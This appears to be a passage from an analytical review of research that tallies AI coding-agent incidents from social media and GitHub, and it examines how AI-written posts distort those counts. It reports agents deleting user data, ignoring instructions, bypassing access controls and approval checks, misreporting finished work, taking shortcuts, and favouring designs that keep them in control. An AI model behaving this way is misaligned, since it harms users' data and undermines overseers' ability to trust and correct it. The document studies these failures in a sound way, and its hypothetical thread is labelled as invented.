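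Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their joint score, the best result of the nine models. An average of two people's scores contains less random error than one person's and is easier to agree with, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Claude was more reliable than the experts. The researchers also chose Claude because it did best on these 52 posts, which biases its result slightly upward.

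The researchers also chose the test posts to include an example of every behaviour they were looking for, along with some irrelevant posts, rather than sampling at random. In the real data, 199 out of 200 posts didn't qualify. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one in 1,000 of those, about 180 of the 895 posts would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts is far too small to detect such a low error rate. The test doesn't measure authenticity either. The experts and Claude looked at the same screenshots, so a convincing fake would have fooled both and counted as agreement.

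### How the study merged duplicates

Merging duplicates matters a great deal on X. One story, about an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

1. Software compared Claude's short summaries of the posts and grouped those with similar wording. This left 809 groups.
2. The software then merged groups that shared a product and a type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts fell within 60 days and the summaries had at least a little wording in common. This left 690 groups.
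3. A final review of every group with three or more posts corrected some of the merges and raised the total to 698. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this review manual, but in their list of software they give Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

The review caught an error by the software, which had chained together six posts about Claude deleting data although they came from different users and described different losses. But the review also split five posts about Replit, an online coding service, into five incidents. The researchers describe one of these posts as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up to a deletion of code, and a third as a round-up of mistakes by several companies' agents. The database deletion appears to be one that Fortune covered in July 2025, nearly three months before the collection period began.

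The study may also undercount incidents. It counts 11 posts over 90 days about Claude deleting a home folder as one incident, but at least two users reported such a loss in November and December 2025.

A few mistakes like these hardly affect a total of 698 or a 4.9-fold rise, but they show how an AI-written retelling could be counted as a new event. If someone asks a model to rewrite an old story and the model changes the product or other details, the software may not match it to the original. There is no evidence that this happened in the data, but the study had no step designed to catch it.

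### Four threats to authenticity, and one that is missing

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways in which a report could mislead them:

- The screenshot is a fake.
- The screenshot is real, but the user exaggerates or lies about what happened.
- The agent made an ordinary mistake that looks like scheming.
- The behaviour comes from an experiment, not everyday use.

The researchers rely mainly on the scoring instructions to deal with all four. Claude had to give low scores to advertising, scams, jokes and posts with unclear context, and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary mistakes. It also marked experiments, which they left out of the count. They looked into the background of some cases, but contacting the people who posted is only a suggestion for future users of the data.

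AI-written posts are not on the list, and no other part of the method deals with them, even though the search terms included "moltbook", the name of a social network for agents. Claude filled in a form for every post, with boxes for jokes, promotion and deliberate misuse, but none for whether a model seemed to have written the post.

The rule that every post needs a screenshot or a chat link gives some protection, since generated text alone doesn't qualify. It gives less protection when the screenshot is of a command line, which contains little except text that a model could have written. The researchers consider chat links impossible to fake. A link is evidence that a conversation took place, but not of what an agent did on somebody's computer.

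Some of the evidence was itself written by an AI agent after a user confronted it. In one incident, an agent recommended a design that would keep it in charge of other systems, and when the user objected, it admitted to a "control bias". A model can produce a plausible motive on request, even if the motive had nothing to do with its earlier behaviour. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, but they don't apply this warning to confessions.

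Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some of the reports may still be inauthentic. They defend using them by pointing to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects to Britain's medicines regulator. The regulator can't be sure of every report, but a large number of them can still reveal a problem. The researchers want to use posts on X in the same way, to find new behaviours worth testing, follow trends and notice spikes.

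This is a good argument for using the posts as an alarm. If 50 people report the same new behaviour in a week, it deserves a closer look even if ten of them made it up. The argument gives weaker support to the 4.9-fold rise, because a trend is only reliable if the share of bad reports stays roughly constant. AI-involved bug reports on GitHub became more common over the same months, and nobody has checked whether AI involvement in these posts on X also increased.

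### What incident databases miss

Shaffer Shane and colleagues turned to X partly because they found existing incident databases unsuitable. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor get many or all of their cases from the news. Journalists prefer stories that are new or emotional, or that involve serious, measurable harm such as a death. They are less likely to cover an agent that ignored an instruction and wasted a programmer's afternoon. Databases can also take days, weeks or months to add a case, but a government responding to an emergency might need the information within hours.

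According to the researchers, the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found on X, though they don't give a number. Part of that gap is by design, because the database collects cases of harm and many of the 698 incidents caused little or none.

The two kinds of source also overlap. The press had covered some of the examples from X, including a lawsuit reported by Reuters, and Matt Shumer's post about his deleted files reached the AI Incident Database through news articles. Increases on X and in a database can therefore come from the same few stories, so one isn't independent evidence of the other.

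News coverage has an advantage because a journalist can call the user and ask for the log, though eWeek had no confirmed cause when it covered the Codex deletions. Databases can add AI-written text of their own, as the OECD did in its entry on those deletions. A researcher who copied the cause from that entry would have added an AI-generated guess to the data, even if people had written all the original posts.

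### What "confirmed" means in a study of GitHub issues

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for harm that coding agents cause during ordinary work, without an attacker. They started with 19 projects and dropped six whose trackers contained mostly interface and installation problems. Three openly available language models voted on each of the 16,586 issues in the other 13. The vote left 789 issues, and three people read these and rejected 242 of them, almost a third.

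In the 547 issues that remained, the most common problem was that agents ignored an instruction or limit the user had set (40%). Agents also took destructive actions such as deleting files (24%), got around access controls (18%) and claimed to have done things they hadn't (16%). An issue could fall into more than one category. The researchers rated 60% of the failures as high or critical in severity, and about two thirds happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. They also reviewed 185 research papers, none of which dealt with destructive actions of this kind.

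Al Hasan and Biswas call the 547 failures "confirmed" because human readers agreed that each issue fitted the study's definition. The term does not mean that a maintainer had verified the event. The readers removed setup errors, feature requests and harmless bugs, but the study had no separate step for removing false reports. Two trained readers agreed almost perfectly with the lead author when they classified samples of 30 and 39 issues, but readers can agree just as well on how to classify an invented report.

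Maintainers in the 101-project data confirmed only about half of the reports they decided on. Those reports were mostly about ordinary bugs, so the rate doesn't apply to the 547 accounts, but at least some of the 547 are probably inaccurate.

The severity ratings also depend on how each report describes the damage. When a model writes the report, it may well make a minor loss, such as an afternoon of someone's time, sound severe, which would raise the rating. No study here measured this effect.

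The researchers dropped issues that maintainers had tagged, or their own readers had recognised, as duplicates. Many of the issues came from Claude Code's tracker, where bots did much of the sorting, so this step may have removed some reports of separate incidents.

Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the issues are self-reported, that users often leave out the exact prompt, and that severe failures are overrepresented. They also say their filters probably removed real failures that were poorly documented, but they don't discuss AI-written reports. In the 101-project data, AI-involved reports tended to be more complete than others, so filters like these may favour them.

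### Agents' confessions as evidence of causes

Al Hasan and Biswas also tried to explain why the failures happened. They attributed 45% of them at least partly to agents giving too little weight to the user's instructions, and 22% to agents taking shortcuts that made a problem look solved. Public issues rarely include a full record of the session, so the evidence for these causes is often limited. In some examples, it comes from the agent itself.

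In one issue, an agent had commented out faulty code instead of fixing it. It later wrote, "I was taking shortcuts by commenting out code". Anyone with the files can check that the code was commented out, but the agent's explanation is much harder to check, and it may have just been agreeing with a user who had complained.

AI-written text can also make it unclear what happened. As an example of agents destroying working features, the researchers cite an issue containing the sentence "I would have broken a working production system", which the agent apparently wrote. The agent had planned a harmful change, but the sentence describes damage it would have done if it had gone ahead.

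The researchers tried to separate faults in the language model from faults in the software around it for only 15 issues. Nine seemed to come from the model and six from the software, a result the researchers call preliminary.

### Reddit posts and the examples made from them

Mittal and colleagues collected all the posts they could get from eight Reddit communities, including r/ClaudeAI, r/Cursor and r/LocalLLaMA, instead of searching for keywords. After removing deleted and non-English posts, they used GPT-5.1 to find cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect or want, excluding general complaints, outages, advertising and hypothetical cases. GPT-5.1 found at least one failure in 2.7% of the posts.

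Two of the researchers labeled 95 posts without seeing GPT-5.1's labels. Averaged across failure types, 95% of the model's labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures the researchers found. As in the other studies, this tested whether the model had understood the posts, not whether the posts were true.

The researchers sorted the failures into 23 types. The most common was an agent continuing to run without making progress (15% of the descriptions), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13%), departing from the expected way of working (12%) and giving a false account of its own work (10%).

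They then asked 73 experienced users which of these failures they had experienced. The answers had almost no relation to how often each type appeared on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03). Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the descriptions on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Few people write a post every time an agent flatters them. Each type had only 14 to 17 answers, so the survey could have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat the number of posts about a failure as a measure of how common it is.

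Mittal and colleagues use Reddit only to identify types of failure. This makes their list fairly resistant to AI-written posts, because one true report is enough to put a type of failure on it, however many invented reports there are. The percentages and trends are more fragile. For example, the share of failures in which agents didn't follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months. The researchers suggest that models got better at following instructions, but a change in who writes the posts could have the same effect.

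They appear to have assumed that people wrote the posts. They described the posts as "human-written" in their instructions for GPT-5.1 and didn't check this when they cleaned the data. The studies that ran AI detectors on Reddit posts didn't report results for these communities, whose members use language models far more than most people.

The researchers paraphrased the example posts in the paper, which protects the users' privacy but makes it hard for readers to find and check the originals. For the survey, they had GPT-5.1 write three short stories about each type of failure, using 10 to 15 real descriptions as material. They asked it to write in a user's natural voice, with "the messiness" of a real post, but to change names and numbers so that nobody could trace the source. The researchers checked all the stories and asked outsiders whether the stories seemed authentic.

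The participants were therefore judging AI-written accounts of agent failures. This is reasonable in a survey, and the researchers are open about it. But the appendix includes 23 of these accounts, and they look much like forum posts. A program that gathers incident reports from the web could mistake them for real events.

### Grading the evidence, whoever wrote the report

Yan studied what people rely on to keep a coding agent under control and how that control fails. A script ranked the 1,161 issues by whether they mentioned an action with real consequences, a limit the user had expected to hold, and an attempt to stop the agent or repair the damage. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked issues that an earlier search hadn't covered and 16 from that search, and reconstructed 30 episodes from 28 issues.

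In 17 of the 30 episodes, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered. In only three episodes, a control failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In 16, the user noticed the problem only after the damage had occurred. The sample was hand-picked, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Yan also classified the episodes alone and didn't carry out a planned consistency check.

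The study's best safeguard is a grade for each episode, which shows how strong the evidence for the cause is.

| Strongest evidence for the cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The reporter's account only | 12 |
| Someone else reproduced the problem, or a controlled comparison showed it | 14 |
| The source code or a proposed code change confirmed it | 3 |
| A maintainer confirmed it | 1 |

Several copies of the same report don't raise the grade, a rule that would help against threads in which AI accounts repeat each other's explanations. The grades also show how little researchers can usually verify. Yan looked for well-documented cases, but the cause still rests on the reporter's word in 12 of 30 episodes.

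Three of the reports disclosed AI involvement. Two people had used AI to help draft their reports, and an agent had written the third. The real number is probably higher, since many people who use AI don't say so.

The agent-written report was about OpenAI's Codex desktop app. When users resumed an interrupted task, the app sometimes showed an old version of the conversation, even though it had saved the later work. Users could easily have repeated work that the agent had already finished.

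The fault occurred because the app expected a whole number in one part of its saved records, but some records contained a decimal such as 82.0. The app skipped those records without a warning and then reused a record number that was already taken, so the displayed history stopped advancing. One reporter ran the relevant code and showed that a decimal triggered the fault and a whole number didn't.

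Yan found the same fault in the source code of the affected version. A maintainer pointed to a fix that the project had merged on 2 September 2026, with a test for this exact case. The fix doesn't repair histories that are already stuck, and Yan didn't check whether it had reached users by 8 September, when data collection ended.

The best-supported explanation in the study came from a report that an agent had written, so a researcher who excluded all AI-written reports would have missed it. Yan used the report as evidence of how the fault worked, but not of what the reporter had been thinking. This distinction is sensible because anyone can test whether a decimal breaks the program, but an agent's text is poor evidence of what a person expected or when they noticed the problem. However, Yan doesn't seem to have applied it everywhere, since the totals for what users had expected include all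 30 episodes.

This kind of check works well for a fault in open source code that happens every time, but less well for a bad decision that a model makes once. In five of the 30 episodes, the agent didn't follow a written instruction that the user had relied on, and in all five the only evidence for the cause is the reporter's account. In one of them, somebody replied that the instruction had no punctuation and could be read in two ways, so Yan treated it as partly a misunderstanding. Ignored instructions and limits were also the most common failure that Al Hasan and Biswas found, so researchers have the weakest evidence for the type of failure they count most often.

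## How AI-written posts could bias what is concluded: a worked model

None of the four studies of agent failures measured how much AI-written posts affected its results. A simple formula shows where such posts could enter a published count, and how large their effect would have to be to change a finding:

published count = (real incidents × share reported × share kept) + false incidents + duplicates

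The share reported is the fraction of real incidents that somebody posts where researchers look. The share kept is the fraction of those that remain after moderation, filtering and merging. False incidents are accepted posts that don't describe a real incident, and duplicates are repeat reports that the researchers failed to merge.

Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in a month and users report 100 of them. The researchers keep 80 of these but also accept 15 false incidents and 5 duplicates, so they publish a count of 100, of which 20% is wrong. The next month, agents again cause 1,000 incidents, but many AI-written posts appear in the channel. The researchers keep only 60 real incidents and accept 30 false ones and 5 duplicates. The count only falls to 95, but 37% of it is wrong, so a stable count is not evidence that the data are clean.

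### Eight routes to error

AI-written text can change the results in at least eight ways. Two change the causes researchers assign to the incidents without changing the count. In the table, a coder is a person or program that sorts posts into categories such as cause.

| Route | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generated posts crowd out real reports | Smaller share kept | Reported by individual maintainers |
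| People or agents invent incidents | More false incidents | Reported by individuals for security flaws, only inferred for agent incidents |
| Copies of one story stay separate | More duplicates | Only inferred |
| Software merges separate incidents | Smaller share kept | Only inferred |
| Moderators or bots remove true reports | Smaller share kept | Measured in Pi's tracker |
| Users stop reporting | Smaller share reported | Measured for programming questions, only inferred for agent incidents |
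| Posts give the wrong cause | Wrong causes | Measured for bug reports |
| AI coders accept a post's diagnosis | Wrong causes | Only inferred, apart from single cases |

The measurements come from software projects and programming sites. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI-written text changed a count of agent incidents through any of these routes.

A genuine screenshot can show an incident that someone staged. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined the posts behind news stories about agents on MoltBook that claimed to be conscious, founded religions or turned against humans. None of these viral themes began with an agent whose posting times looked clearly autonomous. After a restart, people had to reconnect their agents by hand, and anti-human manifestos became about seven times rarer. The paper concludes that people had probably staged much of this through their agents. In the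 study of scheming on X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Claude to score most behaviour that the user had deliberately engineered as 0, but Claude can't apply that rule if the screenshot leaves out the user's instructions.

Merging errors probably matter less. The software in the X study compared Claude's summaries, which gives some protection against reworded copies because Claude may summarise two versions of a story in much the same way. But the summaries could also make separate losses look alike, since one model wrote them all and may have left out the details that distinguished the losses. Nobody reviewed pairs, so a wrongly merged pair would have stayed merged. Still, if six of the 112 posts about the deleted emails had remained separate, the count would have risen only from 698 to 704.

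Combining databases can also create duplicates. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), about a monthly total of more than 300 incidents from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project that grew out of the X study. Anyone who combined the two sources would count the announcement of these incidents as an additional incident.

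The share of incidents that users report is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. According to Eastern Eye, the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 but considers this an undercount because it relies on people who notice an incident and post it on X. Most of these cases came from software developers. AI could lower the share further if users ask the agent what went wrong, get a plausible answer and never post. Users whose first report attracts only AI-generated replies may also not bother to post a second. There is no count of how often either happens.

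### False posts among the 895

Claude accepted 895 of the 183,420 posts it scored in the X study, so a small change in its false-positive rate would greatly change the number of false reports.

| Assumed false-positive rate | False posts accepted | Share of the 895 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 18 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 92 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 183 | 20% |
| 0.3% | 550 | 61% |
| 0.49% | 895 | 100% |

The rate can't be higher than 0.49%, since at that point every accepted post would be a false positive. The 52 test posts can't lower that limit. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and Claude had rejected every one, the true rate could still have been as high as 5.6%, more than 11 times that limit. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would have required a test in which Claude rejected every one of about 3,000 irrelevant posts.

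Checking the accepted posts would take much less work. If researchers investigated 100 of the 895 at random and found 20 false ones, the share of false posts among all 895 would probably be between 13% and 29%.

The false share of the 698 incidents could be higher than the false share of the posts, because the software merges posts about the same story. Many accounts repeat a famous true story, but an invented one may appear only once. If each of the 183 false posts in the 0.1% case counted as a separate incident, they would make up 26% of the incidents.

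"False" here covers every post Claude should have rejected, including jokes, staged behaviour and ordinary mistakes that looked like scheming. Made-up reports written by AI would be only part of that total, and the calculation can't measure their share.

### What it would take to explain the rise

Monthly incidents in the X study rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold. False incidents could have exaggerated the growth, but only if they made up a larger share of the total in the last month than in the first:

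real growth = published growth × (1 − false share in last month) / (1 − false share in first month)

Suppose all 65 incidents in the first month were real. If real incidents grew only as fast as the posts, there would be about 111 in the last month, and the other 208 of that month's 319 incidents (65%) would have to be false. If instead 20% of the first month's incidents were false, the false share in the last month would have to be 72%.

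This is a sensitivity test, not an estimate. It shows how bad the data would have to be to produce this result, and there is no evidence that they were that bad. For comparison, AI was involved in 8.3% of bug reports in the 101 projects in the third quarter of 2026, and many of those reports described real defects. Even under the model's assumptions, there would be a 1.7-fold rise.

A constant false-positive rate can't explain the growth either. At 0.1%, Claude would have accepted about 31 false posts in the first month and 53 in the last. If each counted as a separate incident, real incidents would have risen from 34 to 266, or 7.8-fold, so the published growth figure would be too low. False incidents could account for most of the rise only if the false-positive rate jumped, for example from zero to 0.39%. That would require a change in the posts themselves, such as a wave of staged stories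 after OpenClaw and MoltBook became popular.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also ran statistical tests, which make chance a very unlikely explanation for the rise. But the tests treat every incident as real, so they can't detect a change in the share of false ones.

False incidents can more easily erase a shorter trend. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. If none of June's incidents were false, about 48% of July's would have to be false to erase the increase. June's total was also about half the 319 incidents in the last month of the original study, so the counts haven't risen steadily, although the observatory's methods may have changed since then.

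### How replies can change the coded cause: a hypothetical thread

The count can be correct while the causes are wrong. The following thread is invented.

1. A user writes that a coding agent deleted a folder of family photos. The user had set the agent to ask before deleting anything, but doesn't include a log.
2. Within an hour, four accounts post replies written by models that have seen only the first post. All four say that the user probably turned off approvals or gave the agent full access.
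3. The next day the user posts the session log. Approvals were on. The agent had put the deletion inside a script, and the approval check looked only at the command that started the script.

| What the coder relies on | Coded cause |
|---|---|
| The first post | Unknown |
| The first post and the four replies | The user's settings |
| The most common opinion in the full thread | The user's settings |
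| The log | A gap in the product's approval check |

The incident is real in every row. The four replies add no evidence, since the people who wrote them hadn't seen the log, but they make it look as if there is a consensus about a cause that was unknown. Two coders who read the thread before the log appeared might agree perfectly on the wrong cause.

The same error could reverse a study's main finding. Suppose users' settings actually caused 40 of 100 incidents and the agent or its software caused the other 60. If misleading replies led coders to blame the settings in a third of those 60 cases, the study would attribute 60 incidents to settings and 40 to the agent or its software. A company might then write clearer instructions when it should have fixed the approval check.

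Nobody has measured whether AI-written replies tend to blame users. If they tended to blame the product, the bias would run the other way.

In one real case, a reply telling the user to check their settings would have sounded sensible but been wrong. A user of Google's coding agent Gemini CLI wrote rules to stop it from deleting Git branches, and the tool listed 14 of these rules as active. The agent twice deleted a branch anyway. Yan reports that a contributor to the project reproduced the problem and found that the software had loaded the rules but didn't enforce them for shell commands.

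Diagnoses were already unreliable before AI wrote them, and AI-written ones seem somewhat worse. In the 101-project data, maintainers rejected or corrected 59% of the technical claims that were explicitly AI-generated and 55% of the others. When Liu and colleagues compared claims from the same quarter, the odds of rejection were 1.57 times as high for the AI-generated ones (interval 1.11 to 2.23). The case of Pi's misled agent shows how such a claim can also influence the investigation that follows.

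### When the coder is also an AI

Researchers increasingly use language models to classify reports, but models have had trouble identifying causes from them. In *AutoEmpirical* (2025), the best model identified the root cause of only 49% of bugs, even when given a list of possible causes. Those models are now old, but the study suggests the reports lacked the code and context needed to identify the cause.

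Deciding whether the project is at fault can be just as hard. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) notes that the answer often depends on how the software should behave, who is responsible for the faulty part, and evidence scattered through the discussion. It cites an earlier manual review of more than 7,000 issue reports, in which 33.8% of those labelled as bugs were not requests to correct a fault.

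Some public datasets already rely on AI to classify reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database without manual review. An MIT pilot study compared eight models with expert reviewers, but the models and reviewers can accept the same wrong explanation.

An entry listed in the OECD monitor in July 2026 presents a claim as fact in its headline: "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company". The summary says only that a viral Reddit post "claims" this happened. A researcher who collected only headlines would record both the layoffs and their cause as established. One entry can't show how often this happens.

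### Why choosing detailed reports can favour AI-involved ones

Researchers have good reason to prefer detailed reports, because they can't reconstruct an incident from a one-sentence complaint. But AI-involved bug reports are more often complete than other reports, but not more often valid. They are also longer, with a median of 2,573 characters compared with 1,636 for the others, according to Liu and colleagues.

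Suppose AI is involved in 8.3% of a set of reports, and a researcher keeps only the high-quality ones. At the completeness rates in the 101 projects, the AI-involved share would rise to about 12%. The difference in completeness is smaller within a single project, so the share there would rise to about 10%. A modest preference for high-quality reports wouldn't by itself add many false incidents, but it would favour both failures that leave a clear error message and users who turn to AI for help. It would also give coders more ready-made diagnoses to accept.

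An AI annotator could strengthen the preference. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes a known "verbosity bias", in which language models prefer longer and more detailed options. No one has tested whether this bias raises the scores of long failure reports.

Selecting reports by how much discussion they received could either reduce or increase the influence of AI-written posts on a sample. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) narrowed 18,161 bug reports to 11,288 whose reproduction steps involved a call to a language model, then kept only those with enough engagement from maintainers or other users. A filter like this would drop many bugs that AI discovered, because maintainers often ignore them. But if it counted comments without checking who wrote them, AI-generated replies could bring an otherwise neglected report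 into the sample.

### Which remedy removes which error

No single remedy deals with every part of the formula.

| Remedy | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Wrong causes, some invented incidents | Unreported incidents, convincing fake logs |
| Reproduction | False or wrongly explained faults that recur | Agent decisions that happen only once |
| Separate fields for observation and diagnosis | Guesses that coders treat as facts | False observations |
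| Random audits | Coders' mistakes in counts and trends | Fakes that also fool the auditors |
| Matching with vendor records | Invented incidents, duplicates, an unknown share reported | Incidents that the vendor has no record of |

Logs would help most in identifying what caused a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording the inputs and outputs of every component, including the software around the language model. In the hypothetical thread, such a log would show what the approval check received. The paper suggests that public reports include a redacted log, while developers keep a fuller version with timestamps, anonymised session identifiers and the identity of the model.

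Reproduction is stronger evidence than a log for faults that recur, such as Gemini CLI's unenforced rules, because it tests the claim directly.

The easiest remedy is to record the failure and its proposed explanations in separate fields. Liu and colleagues recommend that projects ask for the original failure first and put AI-generated causes and fixes in another section. Researchers can do the same in their own data. Yan, for example, separated the reporter's claims, the contents of logs, maintainers' explanations and the researcher's own inferences. In the invented thread, the researcher would record in the first field that the folder disappeared, and put the four replies under unverified diagnoses. This doesn't reveal the true cause, but it lets the researcher record it as unknown.

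Random audits are the best way to correct a total. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that combines AI labels with a sample checked by people. It works even if the AI labels are badly biased, as long as researchers know each post's chance of being in the sample and that chance is never zero. If an audit of 200 of the 895 accepted posts found 40 false ones, researchers should apply that 20% rate to all 895. Deleting only the 40 would leave about 139 other false posts in the data.

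*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that experts typically need to label 5–10% of a dataset for such corrections. For all the posts that Claude scored in the X study, that would mean labeling at least 9,000. Researchers could reduce the work by checking a smaller share of rejected posts than of accepted ones, but they would still need to check some rejected posts. If 2 of 2,000 randomly chosen rejected posts described real incidents, Claude would have missed about 180 such posts overall, though with only two cases the plausible range would be about 20 to 660.

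To catch a convincing fake, auditors would need new evidence, such as a log or an interview with the user.

Matching posts with vendor records could provide that evidence and fill the largest gap in the formula. Two posts with the same session identifier describe the same session, even if their wording differs. The records could also show how many users never posted. If a company found 200 deleted home folders in its records and 10 matching public reports, the share reported would be 5%.

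Vendors' files may well contain far more than researchers can see. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026, according to Axios (Mills, 2026). That number isn't comparable with the observatory's 1,600 or so, because a security incident doesn't have to involve an agent that harmed its user. Matching would also depend on the companies' cooperation. Users would have to supply a session identifier, and someone outside the company would need to be able to check the match, since a vendor has an interest in finding that a damaging report was false.
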